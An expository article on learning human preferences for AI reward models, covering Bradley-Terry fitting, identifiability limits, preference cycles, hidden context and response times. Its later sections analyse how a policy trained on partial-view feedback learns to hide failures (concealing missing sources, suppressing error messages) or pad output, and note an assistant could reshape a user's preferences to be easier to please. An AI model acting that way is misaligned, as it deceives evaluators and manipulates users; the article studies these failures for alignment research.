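# Learning human preferences when the true preference is unavailable or changes over time

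## How a reward model is learned, and four ways its target can be out of reach

Reward modelling is a way of training AI systems on human judgement. People compare or rate a system's outputs, and developers fit a function, called a reward model, to those judgements. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method is useful where nobody can write down what a correct answer would be, for instance when judging which of two explanations is clearer. Its most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

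The method tries to learn a target preference, the preference the system ought to serve, from the comparisons, ratings or choices of a person called the evaluator. Standard practice treats the target as a single fixed quantity and the evaluator's judgements as noisy measurements of it. People often don't fit this description. The evaluator may not see the part of the work that matters, may want something different next year, or may not have made up her mind yet. Each question also takes up her time. In any of these situations, the learner has to estimate a target it cannot observe directly and decide how far to act on the estimate.

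### From comparisons to a trained policy

Suppose an assistant writes reports for one reader. For each request it can write a short report or a thorough one, and its developers do not know which she prefers.

They begin by collecting comparisons. The assistant writes two reports, and the reader picks one. Choosing is easier for her than writing a good report herself. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some interfaces allow a tie, while an early one at Anthropic offered eight grades of preference and no neutral point. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to a pair, one output chosen and one rejected, so the main training data doesn't record how strong the preference was.

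The next step turns pairs into scores. It relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of output A in response to request x. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

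Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the thorough report scores 1 point more than the short one, then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, and the model predicts that the reader will pick the thorough report in about 73 of 100 comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 50, and a gap of 2 gives about 88.

In practice the developers have the choices and need the scores, so they run the formula backwards. They look for the function r under which the recorded choices were most probable. If w is the chosen output in comparison i and l the rejected one, they maximise the log-likelihood:

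log L(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ))

At a gap of 1, each choice of the thorough report adds log 0.73 ≈ −0.31 to this sum, and each choice of the short report adds log 0.27 ≈ −1.31. The less expected choice lowers the sum more and also has a stronger effect on the fit. At this gap, each choice of the thorough report pushes the gap up with strength 0.27, while each choice of the short one pushes it down with strength 0.73. If the reader picked the thorough report 73 times and the short one 27 times, these pushes cancel at a gap of ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, where the fitting stops. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. This is the simplest of several limits on what comparisons can establish.

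For a language model, r is usually a large neural network that takes the request and the output and returns one number. Because the same network scores every request, the reader's choice about one report also changes the scores of reports they have never seen.

The last step trains the policy, the rule by which the assistant chooses its outputs. Developers commonly look for the policy π that maximises

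E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs y. The second penalizes moving away from π₀, the policy that the assistant started with. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ).

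Say the assistant started by writing each kind of report half the time. With a gap of 1 and λ = 1, training leaves it writing thorough reports 73% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it writes them more than 99.9% of the time. Whether the second policy serves the reader better depends on why she made the other 27 choices. If they were slips of attention, she wanted a thorough report every time and now gets one. If she made them on days when she was in a hurry and wanted something short, the assistant now gets about one report in four wrong. The Bradley-Terry fit is the same in both cases, unless her requests contain some sign that she was in a hurry.

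Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Its training rule is derived from the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions. Using a separate reward model introduces a further gap, because developers train it to predict comparisons and, as Lambert points out, accuracy at that task is not the same as the quality of the final policy.

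### Learning from what people do

Data can come from ordinary behaviour as well as from comparisons. The reader opens some reports and ignores others, finishes a few, and forwards fewer still. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from such behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour.

To solve it, a researcher has to assume some link between what people want and what they do. Perfect rationality is too strict, since a single careless act would then rule out the true reward function altogether. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, choosing better options with higher probability:

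P(a) = e^(β·Q(a)) / Σ e^(β·Q(b))

Here Q(a) is how good action a is for the person, counting its later consequences, the sum runs over all the actions b open to her, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions. She chooses at random when β = 0 and makes fewer mistakes as β grows. With two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, and a gap of 1 in Q again gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore implicitly assumes that people make mistakes at random and that worse mistakes are rarer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert remarks that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related. He attributes this mainly to the engineering path by which RLHF developed.

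The more ambitious the goal of value learning, the more it matters how a system models human error. *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate people, which can at best match them, from trying to learn a utility function (a score for whole outcomes or histories) that captures what they care about, so that a more capable system could do better than they would. To do better by a person's own standards, the system has to know which of her actions were mistakes. A reader who always skims the last pages of a thorough report may want the assistant to cut them, or she may have a bad habit that she would be glad to lose. Noisy rationality favours the first reading, because it allows for random slips but not for an error that someone makes every time.

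### The two assumptions

Everything above assumes that one fixed target preference exists and that the learner would recover it given enough judgements.

The first claim is usually justified by a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person can rank any two options, her rankings are never circular, and her choices between gambles meet two further conditions (continuity and independence), then a single utility function represents her preferences, and choosing rationally means maximising its expected value. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Evaluators' preferences drift during and after labelling. They depend on context and wording, they can be circular when the options are complex, and they have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number.

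Drift does more harm than an occasional circular choice, which a fit can absorb as noise. Drift shifts the answer in one direction, and more data from the old period only strengthens the mistake. Reinforcement learning does not itself correct these failures, because its classical guarantees apply to a reward function that returns a fixed number for a given state and action. Lambert observes that human preferences do not behave like that.

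In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader objects that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values, so no amount of observation in varied circumstances could yield one consistent utility function. The essayist accepts that, if this is right, any framework in which an AI system optimises the true human utility function is in trouble. He also argues that in principle one could rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and construct a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Another reader replies that "best" is as obscure as the "true utility function" it was meant to replace. This seems right, because although a matching function is easy to construct from an ordering, the construction assumes that a person has a single ordering, which is what the first reader doubted.

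The second claim can fail even when the first holds, though economists have long made both together. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper on how people learn their own tastes, describes the neoclassical assumption that stable preferences exist, that people know them, and that people choose accordingly. It then takes up the economist Charles Plott's idea that people may not know what they like until they have tried it. A reader who has only received short reports could have a stable preference for thorough ones and still choose the short ones every time. The interface also distorts choices, since the way it displays the options influences which one people prefer.

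Some critics would go further and change the target. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) questions the habit of treating preferences as direct expressions of a person's values, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research should stop taking preferences as its basic material. Both papers address what an AI system should serve. Whatever that is, the system still has to learn about it from what people say and do, so it faces the same difficulties.

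### No ground truth, or ground truth out of reach

In 2022, alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Abram Demski and two doctoral students in logic and philosophy of science, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Daniel Herrmann, described the problem in a list of project ideas for PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that pairs AI alignment researchers with people from other fields. Their fourth project, on dealing with the lack of ground truth in human preferences, starts from the claim that preferences are inconsistent, incomplete, unstable and dependent on how a person came to them. They conclude that no principled utility function represents these preferences, so there is no fact for a learner to find. They also warn that a system that looks for coherent preferences where none exist might push people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

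Kumar, Demski, Lopez-Wild and Herrmann planned to borrow from work by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms on comparing one person's utility with another's. No measurement can show whether Anna gets more utility from a concert than Ben does, and Narens and Skyrms treat the comparison as a convention that people can establish together. Kumar et al. suggest treating one person with path-dependent preferences as a group of people, one for each way her preferences might develop, and using such conventions to trade off among them. They propose investigating this approach and leave open whether the result would be satisfactory.

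A reader commenting below the proposal supposes instead that a definite preference exists but is hard to access. The reader compares this to owning shares. Their price moves every day as traders revise their estimates, while the owner will eventually receive dividends that the company has not yet voted on. Alternatively, there may be a sequence of utility functions, one for each moment, that converges, and the limit is what counts. Or finding out more may use up resources, so the agent has to work out which questions are worth asking. The reader asks how to build an agent that acts well in such conditions, and whether it would end up optimising only mildly.

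This setting is more hopeful than the one in the proposal, because a learner with a definite target can be more or less wrong about it, and researchers can try to prove bounds on the error. In the comment, difficulty of access is the general condition, and the other cases are forms of it. "Difficulty of access" is more useful in a narrower sense, where the target is fixed and the evaluator cannot see what it depends on. The market analogy also describes estimates that move around a target that may be fixed. A target preference that itself changes, for reasons unrelated to the agent, is a separate possibility (outside drift), though it can be hard to distinguish from changing estimates of a fixed target using only dated judgements.

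| The target preference | What is fixed | What the learner observes | What goes wrong with the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| is hard to access | the target | judgements based on the part of the outcome that the evaluator can see | the reward model scores how good an output looks to her |
| changes outside the agent's control | at most the pattern or pace of change | judgements from different dates | the fit averages old and new preferences and lags behind the present one |
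| is the limit of a sequence | the end point, if the sequence converges | a finite run of early judgements | the reward model treats provisional judgements as final |
| costs something to query | the target and the price of an answer | only the answers that the agent pays for | the method takes its data as given and has no rule for when to ask |

The reader of reports could be in any of these rows. If she wants nothing important left out but has not read the material behind the reports, she can't tell a short report that omits the crucial finding from one that had nothing to omit. Collecting a thousand more comparisons from her would not help, because she would still be judging the reports without having read that material.

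Her preference may also change, for example because she takes a new job that leaves her ten minutes for each report. Her earlier choices were accurate when she made them, but they no longer reflect what she wants. The new job caused that change, but the assistant could also cause one by sending her only short reports for a year until she lost patience with long ones. In that case, it could gain from making her easier to please.

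She might also say that the assistant should aim for the length she would settle on after living with both kinds for a long time, rather than the one she prefers now. Her choices in the first month are then evidence of where she will end up. The assistant also needs some reason to believe that she will settle, because if she goes back and forth forever, there is no final length to aim for.

Finally, she may know exactly what she wants and be willing to explain it, but every question interrupts her work. She would rather get a suitable report without being asked anything than get the same report after answering a question. This is the comment's point that good outcomes are better when nobody first has to find out that they are good. For AI companies, asking also costs money. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and says that buyers throw away much of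 the first batches while they work out what to ask for.

Several rows can apply to the same reader, and fixing one problem may do little for another. More answers reduce random error but don't remove a blind spot, and answers the assistant collected last year become less useful as the reader's preference changes.

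## What comparisons cannot reveal about a preference

Even if the reader of reports has one fixed preference, sees everything that matters to it, and answers any number of questions, her answers may fit several different preferences equally well. A preference is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. When it is not identifiable, more data can only narrow the estimate to a group of candidates.

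### Scores that fit equally well

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, it can't fix the general level of the scores for any one request. Take any function c of the request and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If people only compare reports on the same topic, and their choices depend only on the difference between the two scores, the comparisons cannot show how scores on different topics relate. Someone could add 50 to the score of every report about tax and subtract 7 from every report about gardening, and the new scores would give every possible set of choices the same probability and fit the data exactly as well.

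The extra term c(x) is harmless as long as the assistant only chooses among outputs for one request. In the formula for the trained policy, it multiplies the weight of every output for that request by e^(c(x)/λ), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The term matters when someone compares scores across requests. If the developers send every report that scores below 2 to a human editor, c partly determines which reports the editor sees, even though the reader's comparisons provide no information about c. It also matters if today's report affects what the reader asks for tomorrow, because an assistant that maximises its total score would then steer her towards requests with a high c.

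The unit of the scores is fragile too, because it comes from the reader's mistakes. If she never made any, she would always pick the better report, however small the gap, and her choices would reveal only an order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that noisy comparisons therefore contain more information than perfect ones. An order alone isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. The assistant could know that she ranks A above B and B above C without knowing whether she would take B for certain over a coin flip between A and C. But the extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. For example, if she is careless on Fridays, her choices on those days will look like weak preferences.

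### A planner and a reward

A learner needs to know how a person makes mistakes before it can work out what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether a learner could learn both from her behaviour.

They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, bias and carelessness. If π is what she does in every situation, a pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π. They assume the learner knows π perfectly, so further observation would add no information.

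Behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed policy π, so the pair is compatible with the behaviour. Using a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever policy a system follows under this uncertainty, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret, where regret is the reward it loses compared with acting on full knowledge.

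One of the compatible pairs is the exact opposite of the truth. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If the reader keeps choosing thorough reports, she may like them and be good at choosing what she likes, or she may hate them and reliably choose what she hates. Both explanations predict the same choices in every situation, including untried ones, so observing her in new environments can't show which is right. But a system designed to satisfy her preferences would write thorough reports under the first explanation and avoid them under the second.

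Most people would dismiss the second explanation and say that a learner should prefer the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Any program that produces a compatible pair can produce π with a short extra step, by applying the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But some useless pairs come very close to that minimum:

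- One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of 0 for everything. A system that accepted it would regard all outcomes as equally good.
- Another has a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. A system that accepted it would copy her, mistakes included.
- The negative of the second pair is also compatible, and would lead a system to do anything except what she does.

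The true pair and its negative also have nearly the same length, since they differ only by two minus signs.

These results assume a programming language in which the simple operations involved have short programs. Mindermann and Armstrong then argue, without claiming a proof, that the true pair is considerably longer than the useless ones. They point to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. A full description of someone's planner would have to state separately how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so they contain information that π does not. If this conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers, and even if it is wrong, simplicity still produces a tie between pairs that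 recommend opposite actions.

The main reply is to make assumptions about human error. People routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and suggest building a minimal set of these "normative assumptions" into the learner. Standard methods already include one such assumption, noisy rationality, which rules out a person who reliably picks what she hates.

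Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in such assumptions the usual models can tolerate. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will still find the best policy if, in every situation, the actions the person takes most often are the best ones, whatever pattern her other errors follow. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β, the number that measures the person's reliability. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption. The reader who always skims the last pages out of bad habit doesn't meet even the loosest of these conditions, because the action she takes most often there is a mistake.

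Skalse and Abate review several attempts to model human error better. Evans and colleagues allowed for people who overweight the near future. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data in a separate step and ran into significant practical difficulties.

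Another reply is to collect different data, for instance by asking the reader whether skimming was a mistake. But her answer is also behaviour, and it has the same two opposite explanations. The answer helps only if the learner already assumes that she is mostly honest and informed about her own mistakes. This assumption is reasonable for most people, but no amount of observation could establish it.

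### Which data are enough for which purpose

Once the learner has a correct model of human error, the remaining ambiguity is smaller and researchers can describe it exactly. Skalse and colleagues group reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a purpose if every function in a group gives the same result for it. The ambiguity from the function c therefore doesn't matter when choosing among reports on one request, but it does when comparing reports across requests.

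Their setting is a sequence of decisions. In state s the agent takes an action a, chance determines the next state s′, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two changes to the reward matter most. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a sequence, each added Φ cancels with the next subtracted Φ, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state. This resembles adding c(x). The other change, redistribution, raises the reward for one chance outcome of an action and lowers it for another while keeping the average the same.

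| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | rewards for steps that cannot happen | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences | potential shaping with one Φ for all starting states; rewards for steps out of reach | yes |
| Error-free comparisons of short stretches | the scale and, in some environments, the relative sizes of rewards | not always |
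| Noisily rational behaviour | potential shaping and redistribution | yes |
| Perfectly rational behaviour | any change that keeps the same best actions | yes, but usually not enough to rank the other policies |

The last row matters in practice because training often doesn't find the best policy, and developers then need to know which of the imperfect policies is better.

All of this applies only if the system learns and uses the reward in the same environment. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, each with probability 0.5. Rewards of 1 and 1 average to 1, and so do rewards of −99 and 101, so a person would behave the same way under both pairs. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 0.51, the action is still worth 1 under the first pair, but it is worth 0.51 × (−99) + 0.49 × 101 = −1 under the second. More extreme pairs can make this difference arbitrarily large. Skalse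 and Abate prove that under any change in the dynamics, however small, the learned reward can be as far from the true one as their measure allows. The same holds for a change in the discount factor if actions affect what happens next. This is a worst case, and a learner might happen to settle on a sensible reward, but the data don't guarantee it.

Comparisons have an advantage when an action can lead to either of two outcomes. An evaluator can judge each outcome separately, which settles how much each is worth, whereas someone who watches a person act sees only her response to the average. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They suggest gathering data from several environments, because most sources have similar ambiguities within a single one.

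### When no score function fits

So far, some score function has always described the reader correctly. Suppose instead that there are three styles of report, A, B and C, and she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. She might do this if she judges each pair on only one of length, detail or tone, chosen at random. Suppose her order from best to worst is A, B, C on length, but B, C, A on detail and C, A, B on tone. Then A beats B on length and tone, B beats C on length and detail, and C beats A on detail and tone.

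If the developers collect each comparison equally often, the fitted model gives the three styles the same score. At equal scores, the model predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair. The reader picks A over B two times in three, which pushes A's score up with strength 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, but she picks C over A just as often, which pushes it down with the same strength. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way. The log-likelihood has only one peak, apart from adding a constant to all the scores, so equal scores are the best fit. The model's predictions are right half the time, although a list of the winner in each pair would be right two times in three. A reader with no preference who tossed a coin would get the same scores.

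When some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted ranking is arbitrary. If the developers collect ten comparisons of A with B for every one comparison of each other pair, the best fit puts A about 0.59 above B, with C halfway between. The model predicts that the reader will choose C over A 43% of the time, but she does so 67% of the time. Her preferences haven't changed, so the ranking comes entirely from which pairs the developers asked about most often.

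Kirchner, in *Inferring utility functions*, tried something similar with a neural network and an artificial list of items, without human evaluators. The network recovered the order from consistent comparisons, even when he made 10% of the choices random. When he added a loop to part of the list, it still found a reasonable order overall but gave items near the loop closer scores. Kirchner suggests that this could be useful, since options that people confuse may have similar value. That is plausible when confusion causes the loop, but the reader above isn't confused. She may care a great deal about length when she attends to it, so equal scores would be a poor summary of what she wants.

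Readers of his essay discuss two ways to repair a loop. Hodge decomposition splits the preferences into a part that comes from a score function and a purely circular part, then drops the circular part. Someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla would end up indifferent among them. The alternative is to find the order that reverses the fewest choices, which keeps more of her opinions but is computationally hard for long lists. It also may not give a single answer, because reversing any one of the three ice cream choices works. *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* uses its own algorithm, whose result is also not unique.

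Economists have looked for principled ways to infer welfare from such choices. In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) lists properties that a good method should have and proves that exactly one method has them all. He assumes that a true preference exists and that the loops come from mistakes, but whether to treat a loop as a mistake is again a judgement about the planner. Fixed scores can also fail in other ways. *Rational inference of relative preferences* draws on studies in which people's preferences shifted systematically when researchers changed the options on offer.

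### Unrecorded context

The reader's choices formed a loop because she attended to different features in different comparisons, and the developers did not record which ones. With that information, they could fit a consistent order for each feature. Without it, the reward model has to combine the different orders by a rule that few developers chose deliberately.

Suppose that on seven days out of ten she slightly prefers a short report, by 1 unit of value, and on the other three she strongly prefers a thorough one, by 10 units. If she always chooses the report she prefers, the short report wins 70% of comparisons, and its fitted score is higher by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. But always writing thorough reports is better for her on average, by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 units. The comparisons record how often she prefers each report, but not how much the choice matters to her.

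*Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a talk on research led by Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw, gives an example with many options numbered from 0 to 1. A lower option's value always equals its number, a. An upper option's value is either 2a or 0, depending on an unrecorded coin flip, so it still averages a. The top option is therefore best on average, but the learned score peaks just below the upper options. If the upper options begin at 0.8, an option just below 0.8 beats all the options under it and half of those above, about 90% in total. An upper option beats only about half of the others.

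An option's Borda count is the share of alternatives it beats. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data ranks options by their Borda counts, averaged over the hidden contexts. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates the theorem for data from a crowd of evaluators, where the hidden context is which evaluator answered.

This rule can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote. Suppose three evaluators rank A first, B second and C third, while two others rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has the higher Borda count, with 7 pairwise wins to A's 6, so the reward model scores B higher. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a failure, while *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a preference for compromise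 over polarising answers. Which description fits depends on the application, but developers should at least know that they are using a voting rule. Hadfield-Menell adds that the rule gives evaluators a reason to misreport what they want to influence the result.

More data of the same kind will not uncover the hidden contexts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs two equally common types of user, each following the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whose rewards can vary without changing the distribution of comparisons. In the simplest case, one type favours A by some gap and the other favours B by the same gap, so the choices split evenly however large the gap is. They would also split evenly if every user were indifferent between A and B. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), binary comparisons can't distinguish lasting differences between people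 from indifference hidden by a forced choice. Adding a "no preference" option would help, and so would asking the same person twice, since someone with a firm opinion should repeat it and someone without one should often switch.

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Hadfield-Menell presents, makes the reward model output a range of scores for each option in place of one number. In one version the model outputs the mean μ and variance s² of a bell curve. If the scores of A and B are independent draws from two such curves, the probability that A's is higher is

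Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. A large variance pulls the prediction towards one half. An option that wins about half of its comparisons against both good and bad rivals will therefore get a high variance, while an option of ordinary quality will not. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. In the example with numbered options, it divides the probability roughly evenly between the highest and lowest scores throughout the uncertain region, which is close to the truth.

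The researchers also tested the method on a dataset in which some evaluators judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, but the training data didn't show which instruction each evaluator had received. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, often set these two aims against each other. The new reward model gave a higher variance to the responses that jailbreaks produced, and using this variance improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Hadfield-Menell considers detection the main benefit, because developers who see a high variance know to look at their data again and record more of the context. The method doesn't reveal what the missing context is.

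### Response times as data

How long evaluators take to choose also gives information about their preferences. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (May 2026) use response times to help a reward model adapt to new people. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones without retraining. They hope such a model could also follow a person whose preferences change.

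The theory covers a very simple transformer and assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The transformer averages her choices and converts that average into predictions with one fixed linear step. A negative theorem states that, for some populations, its predictions for certain people stay wrong however many choices it is given. The reason is easy to see with a single feature. If her weight is θ and her choices are coded as +1 and −1, their average is tanh(θ/2), which flattens out as θ grows. It is 0.46 for θ = 1, 0.76 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 4. A linear step that is correct for θ = 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates a weight of 2 as about 1.65 and a weight of 4 as about 2.09.

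Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices alone are fundamentally insufficient and encode only the direction of a preference, which goes further than their theorem. Skalse and colleagues show that, in this same setting, how often a person picks the better option depends on the size of the gap between the options. Ordinary logistic regression can recover that gap from the choices, but the fixed linear step cannot.

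Response times make the extraction easier. Sun and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. A larger score gap d makes the evidence build faster. With their choice of thresholds, the average choice is tanh(d/2) and the average time is tanh(d/2)/(2d), so dividing one by the other removes the curve:

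d = ½ × (average choice / average time)

Response times are most useful for strong preferences. A person picks the better option 98.2% of the time when the reward gap is 4 and 99.8% when it is 6, a difference that would take many repeated questions to detect. The average decision at the larger gap is about 31% faster. Sun and colleagues prove that with response times, the prediction error for any new person shrinks to zero as the numbers of examples and evaluators grow without limit. The evaluators must share that person's exact reward and answer the same questions, which is a hard condition to meet when the goal is to learn about one individual.

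In simulations, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69.4% to 87.5% on people unlike those in its training data. On people similar to those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. A further test used an existing experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, and choosing a pair gave them one of its two foods at random. With 16 example choices from a new group of participants, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With 4 examples, the gain was smaller, from 58.1% to 60.5%.

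Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably. The report reader's response times would also be hard to interpret, since she spends most of that time reading, and a phone call in the middle would look like indecision. Response times also don't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward. If she reliably chose what she hated, and chose faster the more she hated it, her choices and response times would match those of someone who loved it.

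## Preferences about outcomes the evaluator cannot see

Suppose the reader of reports has one fixed preference, for claims that their sources support. She has no time to open the sources, so she judges each report by its text and by what she assumes the sources say.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a reward model learns from such an evaluator. In their analysis the assistant knows the whole course of events s, including everything it did in the background, while the evaluator gets only an observation o. She fills the gap with a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to each course of events that might lie behind what she sees. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the value she expects in place of the score:

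G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

G(s) is the true value of s, and the sum runs over all courses of events. Developers who fit an ordinary reward model to the evaluator's choices recover G_obs, the value that outcomes appear to have. If a given course of events always produces the same observation, then with unlimited data they will arrive at a policy that maximises average apparent value. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it fits the same choices.

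### Hiding failures and paying for appearances

Suppose each report rests on one central claim, and the assistant searches for a supporting source, which it finds 70% of the time. When it finds one, it can write a plain report or add a long appendix that documents the search. The appendix proves that the claim is sound but wastes some of the reader's time. When it finds no source, it can admit the gap or write a plain report that hides it. The reader can't tell which plain reports hide a gap, and she believes that 80% of them have sound claims.

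| Result of the search | What the assistant writes | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| source found | plain report | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| source found | report with appendix | 9 | 9 |
| no source | report that admits the gap | 4 | 4 |
| no source | plain report that hides the gap | 0 | 8 |

The best policy writes plain reports when it finds a source and admits the gap when it doesn't. Its average true value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, but its average apparent value is only 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. The policy that looks best adds an appendix to every sound report and hides every gap. Its average apparent value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7, but its average true value is 6.3.

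This policy fails in both ways that Lang and colleagues define. *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy looks better than a reference policy and makes the evaluator overestimate more. Here the reference is the best policy, which never leads the reader to overestimate a report. The learned policy leads her to overestimate by 8 points in 30% of cases, or 2.4 on average. *Overjustification* means that a policy makes the evaluator underestimate less than the reference does, but delivers less true value. The appendices remove an average underestimate of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, but they lower the true value of every sound report by one point. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and in both cases the policy changes what the reader sees but not what she wants.

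Making her more suspicious or more trusting doesn't solve the problem. If she believes that a share q of plain reports are sound, a plain report looks worth 10q to her. Hiding a gap raises a report's apparent value when 10q is above 4, and adding the appendix raises it when 10q is below 9. She therefore gets both failures when q is between 0.4 and 0.9, only hidden gaps when it is above 0.9, and only needless appendices when it is below 0.4. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where events fully determine what the evaluator sees. If no policy both looks best and is truly best, any policy that looks best shows at least one of the two failures relative to any truly best one.

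*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) expresses the same point as a sum. A policy's evaluation error is its apparent value minus its true value. A worse policy can look best only if its error is higher than the better policy's by at least the true value it gives up. In the example, the errors are 8.7 − 6.3 = 2.4 for the worse policy and 6.8 − 8.2 = −1.4 for the better one. The difference of 3.8 exceeds the true loss of 1.9.

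A reader who knew how the assistant behaved would not be fooled for long. Under the learned policy, every plain report has a hidden gap, so she should set q to 0. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it gives correct feedback on average, though they consider this case unrealistic.

Their own two examples test the mathematics with a simulated evaluator built to fit it. In both, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages in the first example, and in the second it can produce a verbose log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. The trained behaviour switched at exactly the predicted level of suspicion in the first example and matched the prediction in all but four of the settings tried in the second.

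### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A learner with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs could link her feedback to the events she thought she saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could infer that the evaluators liked grasping, and train for that.

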